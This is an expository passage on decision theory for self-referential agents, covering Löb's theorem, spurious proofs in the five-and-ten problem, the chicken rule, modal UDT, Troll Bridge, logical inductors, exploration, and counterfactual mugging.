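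The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", and suppose that □P → P is provable.

1. If L is provable, then so is P. A proof of L is a proof of "if L is provable, then P", and from the proof of L one can also prove that L is provable.
2. By our supposition, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
3. That is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
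4. L is therefore provable, and P follows from step 2.

The argument for the $5 bill puts S in the place of P:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5.
3. Taking the $5 makes both halves of S true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the agent and the world, so the conclusion in step 4 is itself provable.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

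The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Further thought will not correct this choice, because everything the agent has proved is true. It mistakenly treats a vacuous truth about taking the $10 as information about what doing so would lead to.

Steps 2 and 5 assume that the search is long enough and that the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, but Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P may have to be than the proof of □P → P. The theorem can also help agents. If each of two programs cooperates when it proves that the other will cooperate, both cooperate.

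#### Shorter proofs, checked proofs and doubt

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, since it takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if a proof leads it to. An agent that instead looked at short proofs first and acted on the first one that covered both bills would take the $10, because the real payoffs are very easy to prove.

This works only while the world is simple. Slepnev's 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world program that runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof must now include the steps of that calculation, while a spurious proof in favour of the $5 can leave them out, because the program never reaches the $10 branch. If the slow branch paid nothing, taking the $5 would be correct, but the agent could still choose it because of a similar spurious proof.

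In the main example in Slepnev's post, the agent does not search for proofs itself but receives one from a second program, and acts on it only after checking that it is valid. Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to construct a second program that gives the agent a valid proof in favour of the $5. Checking the proofs is therefore not enough, because which valid proof the agent sees can determine what it does.

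Making the agent slightly unsure which problem it faces does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way when it reasons about that case.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy was a rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's 2011 agent puts it first:

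1. If it is provable that I will not do a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a u such that "if I do a, the utility is u" is provable.
3. Take the act with the highest u.

Step 1 is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent found a proof in PA that it would not take the $10, it would take the $10, and the proof's conclusion would be false. If PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, no such proof exists, so the agent never acts on this rule.

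This also removes the spurious proofs. Suppose that "if I take the $10, I get nothing" were provable. The world's code also lets us prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together these would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which we have just seen is not provable. Only the genuine payoffs can be proved, so the agent takes the $10. By the same argument, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev says that the proof carries over easily to a prisoner's dilemma between identical players.

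To get past step 1 of the rule, the agent must know that no proof of a certain kind exists. It can't establish this by searching, since there is always a longer proof to try, so Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein consider this acceptable in a definition of good choice that nobody intends to run. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worries instead that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

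### Starting from the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that has no explicit chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and adopts the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such policy for any outcome, it adopts the first policy on its list.

With the two bills, the agent first checks whether either act provably yields $10. It cannot be provable that taking the $5 yields $10, because the agent might then take the $5 and get only $5, which would show that PA is unsound. Taking the $10 does provably yield $10, so the agent takes it. It does this before checking which acts provably yield nothing, so a spurious proof that the $10 is worthless would not affect its choice.

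If this agent considers the $10 bill first, it can prove in advance that it will take that bill. Every statement about what happens if it takes the $5 is then vacuously true and provable, including that it gets $10. But the search has already stopped, so self-knowledge is not always dangerous to an agent that searches in this order.

*A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a post from 2018, reaches a similar procedure from a different starting point. It uses tables that give a payoff for each act, such as "$5 for the $5 bill, nothing for the $10 bill". An agent that stops at the first table it can prove may stop at that one. In the post, the agent instead finds every provable table, assigns each act the highest payoff that any of them lists, and takes the act with the highest assigned payoff. The correct table is always among them. A false table could lead the agent to a worse act only by listing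 a payoff for it at least as high as the best act's real payoff, and the agent would then refute the table by taking that act.

This protection covers only the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low", where "high", "medium" and "low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the search is used to find this program's best option. The program provably never returns "medium", and a false statement implies anything, so one can prove that returning "medium" leads to the best outcome, 3. The search may then identify "medium" as the best option, and nothing refutes this because the program still returns "low".

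#### Agents that know their search order

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly when this kind of agent goes wrong. His agent has a halting oracle and, for each act, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order that the agent knows. It goes down each list until it reaches a payoff that is provable for that act, then takes the act with the highest payoff found.

Benson-Tilsen proves that what the agent does depends only on the true payoffs and on the first entry in each list. Applied to the two bills, with ties going to the $10, his theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is

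- less than $5, and
- less than the first payoff it tries for the $5.

An agent that first tries $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill will take the $5. If it first tries $0 for both bills, it will take the $10.

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance can guarantee itself the best one only if it starts every list with the highest possible payoff. If such an agent could prove that it would not do some act, it would assign that act the highest payoff and, unless another act tied with it, do it. This is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that "playing chicken is the only way to win". The theorem covers only agents of this design in worlds where the payoff depends on the act alone. He takes it as a small piece of evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

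### The version in provability logic

One can remove the oracle by using provability logic, which uses letters for statements and □ for "it is provable that". *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial by Fallenstein, begins with an agent that gets 10 for taking the first of two actions and 5 for taking the second. The agent takes the first action if that provably leads to 10, and otherwise takes the second.

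Let a stand for "the agent does the first act" and u for "the payoff is 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

a ↔ □(a → u)

u ↔ a

Replacing u with a in the first line gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since "if a, then a" is trivially provable, the right-hand side is true. So a is true, and the agent does the first act.

The same method works with more acts and outcomes. The world's equations may mention the agent directly because the world runs the agent, but the agent can only reason about the world, not run it, so its equations may mention the world only inside boxes. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The solution can be found mechanically, so an ordinary computer can work out what the agent does. The agent is called modal UDT because provability logic is a kind of modal logic.

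#### How well it does

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other decision theory written in the same logic. The result covers provably extensional problems, where one can prove that the payoff depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. On such a problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the other theory if modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove what the other theory does and what payoff it gets.

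Suppose the rival provably does a and gets outcome o. Because the problem is extensional, "if I do a, I get o" is also provable for modal UDT. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome downwards, so it stops either at this statement or at an earlier one with an outcome at least as good. Since the axioms are true, it gets the outcome in the statement where it stops.

According to a comment on the post, the agent can use a strong enough axiom of consistency instead of special axioms for each problem. This axiom states that no contradiction is provable, or provably provable, and so on to some depth. The result also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule, according to the same comment.

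How strong the axiom must be depends on the problem, and no single agent does best on every extensional problem. For any agent, one can write a game that computes which action the agent takes, pays nothing for that action and pays $10 for any other. The agent gets nothing, although a program that always took a different action would get $10. An agent with stronger axioms could win this game, but someone could then write a new game that it would lose.

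Slepnev, who came up with modal UDT, points out two more limits in the comments on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*. The agent is "single player only", because two such agents may each be unable to prove what the other will do. He also thinks the actual world looks more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by simple rules) than a formula of provability logic.

### A reward that depends on what is provable

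The optimality result does not cover problems in which the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent. For example, suppose the $5 bill still pays $5, but the $10 bill pays nothing if it is provable in PA that the agent will not take it, and $10 otherwise.

A program that always takes the $10 gets $10, since PA is sound and there is no proof that the program will do otherwise. Modal UDT, reasoning in PA, takes the $5. The argument concerns this statement:

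C: If I take the $10, then it is provable that I do not take the $10.

1. Suppose that C is provable. By the rules of the game, it is then provable that taking the $10 pays nothing.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes the $10. Its search runs from the best outcome downwards and would have stopped at the $5 bill's certain $5, so it must have proved that the $10 bill pays $10 or $5.
3. The agent now has proofs of two different payoffs for the same act, which together prove that it does not take the $10.
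4. So if C is provable, C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent therefore proves that taking the $10 bill would pay nothing, and takes the $5. Adding an explicit chicken rule does not change this. The rule would make the agent take the $10 only if the agent had proved that it would not do so, and the bill would pay nothing in that case too.

A proof-based agent weighs the worlds in which the axioms of PA hold, because an act provably leads to an outcome if it does so in all of them. Some of these are strange worlds containing a "proof" that the agent won't take the $10, although no such proof exists in reality. In this problem, the agent takes the $10 only in those strange worlds. The chicken rule ensures that the agent takes each possible act in at least one world, but here taking the $10 goes badly in that world for an irrelevant reason.

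One can reply that any agent reasoning in PA will fail on some problems. If the better act depends on whether PA is consistent, for instance, the agent will find no proof about either act and fall back on its default. But in that case the agent can at least tell that something is wrong, because the proofs are missing. In the game with the two bills, it proves exactly one payoff for each act and has no such warning. Reasoning from stronger axioms would get it the $10, but only until somebody rewrote the rule about the $10 bill to refer to those axioms.

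### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski presents a harder case in *Troll Bridge* (2019), and credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the first version, the payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent stays where it is

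The agent looks for the best provable payoff for each act and takes the act with the higher one, crossing if they tie. This is the kind of procedure that succeeds in the five-and-ten problem. Now consider the statement

B: If I cross, the payoff is −10.

1. Suppose that B is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since staying provably pays 0, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
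4. By line 1, it is also provable that crossing pays −10. The two results together prove that the agent does not cross.
5. Anything at all about crossing is then provable, including that it pays 10. An agent with a proof of that crosses, and this is provable as well. So it is provable both that the agent crosses and that it does not.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
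7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10, which is B. So if B is provable, B is true.
8. All of this reasoning can take place in PA, so by Löb's theorem B is provable.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded, because the agent is reasoning as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the agent can't prove that PA is consistent.

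One commenter thought the reasoning seemed sane when restated this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I must be inconsistent, and I had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads without assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise she could reason in a circle, avoiding a move only because it looks mad and thinking it mad only because she avoids it.

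Another commenter objected that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no proof. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's sensible behavior depended on such a detail, and that one can usually adjust the troll to match.

#### When the agent can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, because it could accept a small risk that its logic is faulty. If it gave this a probability of one in a thousand, crossing would be worth

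0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × −10 = 9.98

This hope has a precedent. Demski and colleagues recall that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard, and that Stuart Armstrong noticed the obstacle did not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

Demski's second agent is certain of everything provable. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses, and if it gives staying a probability of 0, it stays. These clauses apply the chicken rule to probabilities, and they also prevent the division by zero that is a problem for EDT. If neither clause applies, the agent takes the act with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two acts tie. This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause.

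Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. It must have crossed because of the first clause, so the bridge explodes. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing has utility −10, so it stays.

Here the decision itself is a mistake. The agent would give up the 10 however small the loss from the explosion, even a millionth of a unit. Forcing it to cross at random now and then doesn't help if the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a bad reason. Even an agent with learned probabilities can cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the proof. An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid the mistake if it starts out optimistic enough to cross.

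Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, the agent avoids an act because it is a sign of an internal fault, even though the act does not cause the fault. He suggests that proof-based agents behave like followers of EDT because both evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. A follower of CDT would hold the consistency of arithmetic fixed, since crossing the bridge does not affect it, and would cross if the risk was small.

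#### What is left of the repairs

The chicken rule and the search from the best outcome downwards both fail in the game with the provability condition, at least when the game refers to the agent's own axioms. They also fail in Troll Bridge, as do random exploration and the chicken rule for probabilities. Eisenstat's original example targeted another proposal, in which the agent trusts a conclusion about an act only if its proof is short compared with any proof that the agent will not do the act.

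Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without something like the chicken rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs, even in problems as simple as choosing between two bills, but an agent with the rule is vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Spurious proofs are much the more common danger, so dropping the rule would do more harm than good unless there were another way to exclude them, perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals. Troll Bridge may also be too hard to solve, and agents who reason about their own logic may always be vulnerable to something like it.

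A more radical option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three common assumptions about belief: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple "if–then" step, whenever it believes something it also believes that it believes it, and it believes every theorem. Many standard models of knowledge and belief make all three assumptions, and the paper shows that these models become inconsistent once agents can reflect on themselves. It offers two logics that avoid the problems the theorem causes. An agent using one of them might escape the arguments about the bills and the bridge, but it would still need a way to work out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do.

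## Giving probabilities to one's own choice

An agent that reasons with probabilities can evaluate an act without proving anything about it. It can treat an act it probably won't do as a rare event and estimate how such events usually turn out. To do this, it needs a probability for its own act, and decision theorists disagree about whether a list of weighted worlds should include one.

The statistician Leonard Savage left such probabilities out of the framework he published in 1954, which economists still rely on. His states describe only matters outside the decision-maker's control, and an act is a function f that assigns a consequence to each state:

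EU(f) = sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

The walker with the umbrella has probabilities for rain and sun but none for what she will do. Savage showed how to recover P and u from a person's preferences, provided that she ranks every function from states to consequences, even those nobody could carry out. With two states and three possible outcomes (dry but encumbered, wet, and dry and unencumbered), the walker has to rank nine acts, though only two are available to her. The other seven include impossible acts, such as one that gets her wet only when it doesn't rain.

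Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, object to both features. They think that an agent who is part of the world should be able to hold beliefs about anything she can consider, including what she will do, and should not have to rank things she thinks impossible. They prefer a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In it, acts, states and consequences are all propositions in a single algebra, a collection in which one can join propositions with "and", "or" and "not". With a finite list of worlds, the value of a proposition A is

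U(A) = v(A) / P(A), where v(A) = sum over worlds W in which A is true of P(W) × U(W)

When A is an act, this is the EDT formula. But A can be any proposition with a positive probability, such as "I will either take the umbrella or leave it". If the walker is 75% sure that she will take it, that proposition is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75 to her.

Herrmann and his co-authors separate the framework from the rule for choosing. A follower of CDT can use the same algebra and replace the conditional probabilities with causal ones, so an argument for including acts in the algebra is not an argument for EDT. They don't claim to have solved every problem that arises when an agent is part of its own model, and Herrmann thinks the framework needs more work to represent how someone comes to see a thing as under her control.

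*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework for a more practical reason. Someone who thinks further about her values may distinguish options she had treated as one. Representing her uncertainty about which of these finer options she will take requires probabilities for her own acts.

### Predicting a choice while making it

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines two arguments by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi against such probabilities. One starts from the idea that a person's probability for something is the rate at which she would bet on it. Suppose the walker can pay 0.5 units for a bet that returns 2 if she leaves her umbrella at home. She should accept the bet and leave the umbrella, because that gives her 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 units, while taking the umbrella without betting gives her 5. If the same bet is a tenth of the size, betting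 and leaving the umbrella gives her only 4.15, so she should decline the bet and take the umbrella. The odds are the same in both cases, so her willingness to bet can't be measuring how likely she thinks she is to leave the umbrella.

The other argument is that these probabilities would be useless, since she will choose by comparing her options and not by forecasting the result.

Alan Hájek defends these probabilities in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he rebuts many of the arguments against them and suggests several uses for them. The walker's bets show that betting is a bad way to measure what someone expects herself to do, but she may still have expectations. It is hard to argue that these probabilities are useless when there is a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT who knows her own habits will use a forecast of her own choice to conclude that the opaque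 box is probably empty.

Meulemans and colleagues build agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and that initially assign more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description of one agent also applies to the other. These agents therefore initially expect others to resemble them somewhat, and they treat their own choices as evidence about what others will choose. As a result, they reason like followers of evidential decision theory and cooperate with their copies.

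### Acts with little or no probability

Like EDT's formula, the Jeffrey–Bolker formula gives no value to an act with probability zero. Herrmann and colleagues count it as a strength that the framework excludes events the agent is certain won't happen. This is sensible for an alien invasion but awkward for an option, because someone who is sure she will refuse an offer can't check whether refusing is better than accepting.

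An act with a tiny probability has a value, but the agent judges it by the strange worlds in which she does it. In the cosmic ray problem, a woman who is nearly certain that she will take $1 associates taking the $100 with brain damage. Small errors in the agent's probabilities also matter more for unlikely acts, as *Musings on Exploration* points out. Suppose an act has a probability of 0.0001 and turns out well in 80% of the worlds where the agent does it. The probability that she does it and it turns out well is then 0.00008. If she puts this at 0.00003 instead, an error of 0.00005, her estimate of the act's chance of turning out well falls from 80% to 30%.

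### Pricing logical claims

If an agent can read its own source code, its choice is a mathematical fact that it hasn't yet worked out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A proposition can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

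Their alternative treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. The market has three parts:

- A deductive process slowly proves theorems and publishes them.
- Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence.
- Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at those prices.

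A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can exploit the market.

Many good properties follow from this condition. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for distant digits of pi that it couldn't calculate quickly, a trader could profit by selling, so the price must approach 10 cents. A logical inductor also never becomes certain of a sentence that its axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, though the known method is far too slow to use.

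Levine still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It appeals to decision theorists because those statements can be about the reasoner. *Logical Induction* (2016), which gives the full account, describes it as a first step towards models of rational agents that must reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction. The obvious next step is to give the agent EDT's rule. On day n, the agent looks up the market's expected utility conditional on its doing each act, and takes the act for which it is highest.

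### A false belief that costs nothing

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can go wrong with the $5 and $10 bills. Taking the $5 has a utility of 0.5 and taking the $10 has a utility of 1. There is a logical inductor with which the agent takes the $5 forever, even though it faces the choice every day and can learn from the results.

Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It deals in conditional contracts, which return everyone's stake if their condition turns out to be false. Each day it spends its wealth to hold the market at two prices:

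Expected utility if the agent takes the $5: about 0.5

Expected utility if the agent takes the $10: about 0

The agent takes the $5 and gets 0.5. The trader's first set of contracts was accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its second set was absurd, but those bets are refunded because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader can therefore repeat this every day without losing money. Other traders may correctly value the $10 at 1, but they have too little money to move the price, and they can't make more from correct bets about an action the agent never takes. Garrabrant compares this to the spurious proofs that mislead proof-based agents.

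Sam Eisenstat notes in the comments that this example is easy to fix by requiring the market to be certain of whatever has already been proved, since the payoffs of the two bills are simple to prove. But the logical inductor was meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its acts lead to and has to generalise from experience, and the fix isn't available there. Another commenter suggested adding traders who bet on every act, so that the market would start each decision by giving each act at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't hurt the rich trader, who loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

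Garrabrant's construction shows that some logical inductors fail, but not how many. Eisenstat explains that their behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers imagine a hostile trader with a lot of money as a worst case. The difficulty also arises outside markets. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle on behaviour that is nearly the best according to the agents' own beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong about an act the agents never try.

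### Exploring at random

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every act. Garrabrant's modified agent takes any act whose market probability is below some small number ε, such as 1%. Because the agent can't always avoid the $10, the rich trader's contracts eventually come due, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

This would be a poor rule for an agent with a dangerous option, such as a button that destroys the world, because an agent that tries everything will eventually press it. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that the agent can now take the $10 in two ways, by preferring it or by exploring, which may have different results. In particular, a predictor may be able to foresee the preference but not the exploration.

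His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. The agent receives the value of its bill plus 100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000 to keep utilities small.) If it explores on 1% of days, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff on days it takes the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $10 |
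|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes the $10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 gets about $104 a day. On the rare days when it explores by taking the $10, it gets $109, so it concludes that the $10 is better. As it switches, the market comes to predict the switch, and the agent's income drops to about $11. Its occasional experiments with the $5 then bring in only $6, so it never goes back. These experiments accurately measure the effect of taking a bill unexpectedly, but the large reward depends on the market predicting that the agent will take the $5. For the same reason, Garrabrant's agent will learn to defect against an opponent of similar ability that is trying to imitate it.

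*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore on a schedule that others can predict, but the agent's own market can then predict it too. On a day when the agent knows it will take the $5, taking the $10 again has a probability near zero, and the expected utility of taking the $10 can again be almost anything.

*Musings on Exploration* describes a version of Troll Bridge in which exploration doesn't help either, because the troll destroys the bridge only when the agent crosses in order to explore. An agent that crosses only to explore never learns that crossing for any other reason is safe.

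Abram Demski would rather have agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he hopes to prove that such agents learn what they need to if they believe that no act is catastrophic. Agents that experiment this way avoid pressing the button that destroys the world, but an agent that is already certain the $10 is worthless sees nothing to gain from an experiment.

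### Bets that are refunded

Demski also wants to change what a conditional probability is. The ratio formula, P(W | A) = P(W and A) / P(A), is often treated as its definition. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula fails even as an analysis of the concept, because every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many cases the formula can't handle, such as genuine possibilities with probability zero. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, sets out the alternative of treating conditional probability as basic and the ratio formula as at best a true statement about it.

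An agent with basic conditional probabilities can have a value for an act that it is certain not to do, but its ordinary probabilities don't determine that value. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that probabilities conditional on zero-probability events have no logical connection with ordinary probabilities. Combining the ordinary part of one consistent set of beliefs with the zero-probability part of another gives a third consistent set. So the agent could believe that the unwanted $10 bill is worth 10, or nothing, without contradicting its other beliefs.

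Demski's proposal also applies to acts with positive probability. In a market, one normally builds a conditional bet out of ordinary ones, by betting that A and W will both happen and hedging against A not happening. If someone proves that crossing the bridge leads to an explosion, a share in "the agent crosses and there is no explosion" becomes worthless, so the conditional probability of a safe crossing drops to zero. This is how the Troll Bridge argument works against EDT. Demski wants a contract that is refunded if the agent doesn't cross, and whose price need not change because of the proof. An agent that has always crossed safely could then still expect to cross safely. In a comment on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, he claims that an EDT-like agent could in this way avoid both Troll Bridge and the mistake with the two bills.

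He illustrates why the refund matters with a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which the clear box holds $1 and a perfect predictor may put $10 in the other. If the market gives one-boxing a probability of one half, a trader that thinks the contents don't depend on the act values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. A second trader, which thinks the contents match the act, values them at $10 and $1. If the agent takes one box and finds $10, the second trader wins its bet on one-boxing and gets its stake back on two-boxing. Without the refund, the first trader could insist that two-boxing would have paid $11. Nobody could prove it wrong, and the second trader would probably lose the money it had bet on two-boxing paying $1.

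The proposal is attractive, but Demski had not constructed the contracts when he published it, and he thought the agent would probably still have to take any act whose probability fell too low. He calls the proposal a radical departure from the ratio formula, since philosophers who reject the formula as a definition generally still accept it wherever P(A) is above zero.

### Keeping promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The theory defines a reward only for the act the agent takes, and does not try to estimate the rewards that other acts would have brought.

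An example shows the problem with assuming that an agent knows every logical fact. The agent can take a guaranteed 1/2 or an adversarial offer, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the guaranteed 1/2 in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it knew that it would take the 1/2, the offer would be worth 1, so it should take the offer. If it knew that it would take the offer, the offer would be worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. No agent can therefore both know every logical fact and choose the better option.

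In their theory, the agent makes a choice each round and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent either comes to match the promise or keeps testing the hypothesis by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

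These conditions rule out Garrabrant's failure with the two bills, whose rewards are 0.5 and 1. An agent that takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 has to test the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1", and every test yields a reward of 1. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times, after which its estimate must be 1. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must nearly always take the $10. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless has no influence, because the agent considers only hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects. By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2 over the adversarial offer.

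Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for instance 1/(n × i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list. The allowances shrink towards zero but add up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis, so one that has run out of wealth can always save enough to bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

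It also learns sensible odds for mathematical facts. Suppose that each round it chooses between a fixed sum and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to bet when the sum is below 1/2 and to take the sum when it is above. The only guidance in Bayesian theory is to calculate the digit.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, as a follower of EDT would. The proof requires that one-boxing reliably earns the reward the hypothesis predicts, so the predictor must be able to foresee the agent's tests. It doesn't cover Garrabrant's predictor, who can't tell when the tests will happen. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but the theory doesn't ensure that they will. Their play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself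 with a fixed choice.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't require their agent to randomise. They find such a requirement implausible, partly because rules for minimising regret can make an agent minimise the rewards it actually gets. Their agent does have to experiment, though, so it would test a hypothesis that predicted a great reward for pressing a dangerous button. The theory describes only the agent's long-run behaviour, when rewards are never below 0 and another decision always follows, so it doesn't cover a choice that someone faces only once.

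### Ignoring a digit of pi

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the agent has accurate beliefs about every act. Imagine a predictor who is much more powerful than the agent and can foresee its experiments, but who lacks one piece of information, a random bit b that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent sees b and then takes the $5 or the $10. Its payoff is

value of the bill + b × 100 × (predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 if b = 0)

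If b is 1, the agent would like the predictor to expect it to take the $5 when b is 0, but taking a bill now doesn't affect that. If b is 0, the forecast makes no difference to its payoff. So it takes the $10 either way, the predictor foresees this, and it always gets 10. If it took the $5 whenever b was 0, it would average

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 57.5

This case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Garrabrant thinks such cases are common because people who don't have a secret often benefit from acting as they would if they had one, as poker players often do. Before learning b, the agent would also want to commit to taking the $5 when b is 0, so it has a reason to replace its own decision theory.

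A Bayesian agent could avoid this by returning to the probabilities it had before it saw b and choosing a policy. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its early probabilities can be terrible (the definition restricts only what traders can gain over time) and it improves them by computing more, rather than by deleting worlds from a complete initial list. Garrabrant reports an attempt to give logical reasoning a prior that an agent could return to, but it did not work for this purpose.

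Jessica Taylor put a version of counterfactual mugging to shminux that illustrates the difficulty. It replaces the psychologist's coin with the 1,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the psychologist asks you for $5. If it is even, he pays you $1,000,000, provided that he predicted, before he knew the digit, that you would have paid if it were odd. If you have never looked up the digit, you can treat it like a coin, so the policy of paying is still worth almost half a million dollars.

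The digit is 9. Once you know this, can you still take the policy's point of view?

With a coin, you can work out what the psychologist does in a world where it landed the other way, because that world is consistent. A world in which the 1,000th digit of pi is 8 contradicts arithmetic, and you can derive anything from a contradiction. Taylor shows the problem with a simpler falsehood, 1 + 1 = 3. It implies that 2 = 1 + 1 = 3. But you can also write 2 as (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1), which becomes (3 − 1) + (3 − 1), or 4. What is true in an impossible world therefore depends on the order in which you reason about it. In the same way, you could conclude that the psychologist in the pi world pays $1,000,000, pays nothing, or does both.

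One could instead consult the agent as it was before it calculated the digit. That earlier version could easily give each parity a probability of one half. But paying is the better policy only if it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one in 200,000, and to judge that, the agent has to work out how its own program is related to the psychologist's prediction. Demski objects in his comments on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that an agent ignoring what it has learned about logic has no reason to trust its beliefs about how source code and behaviour are connected, because discovering those connections takes reasoning.

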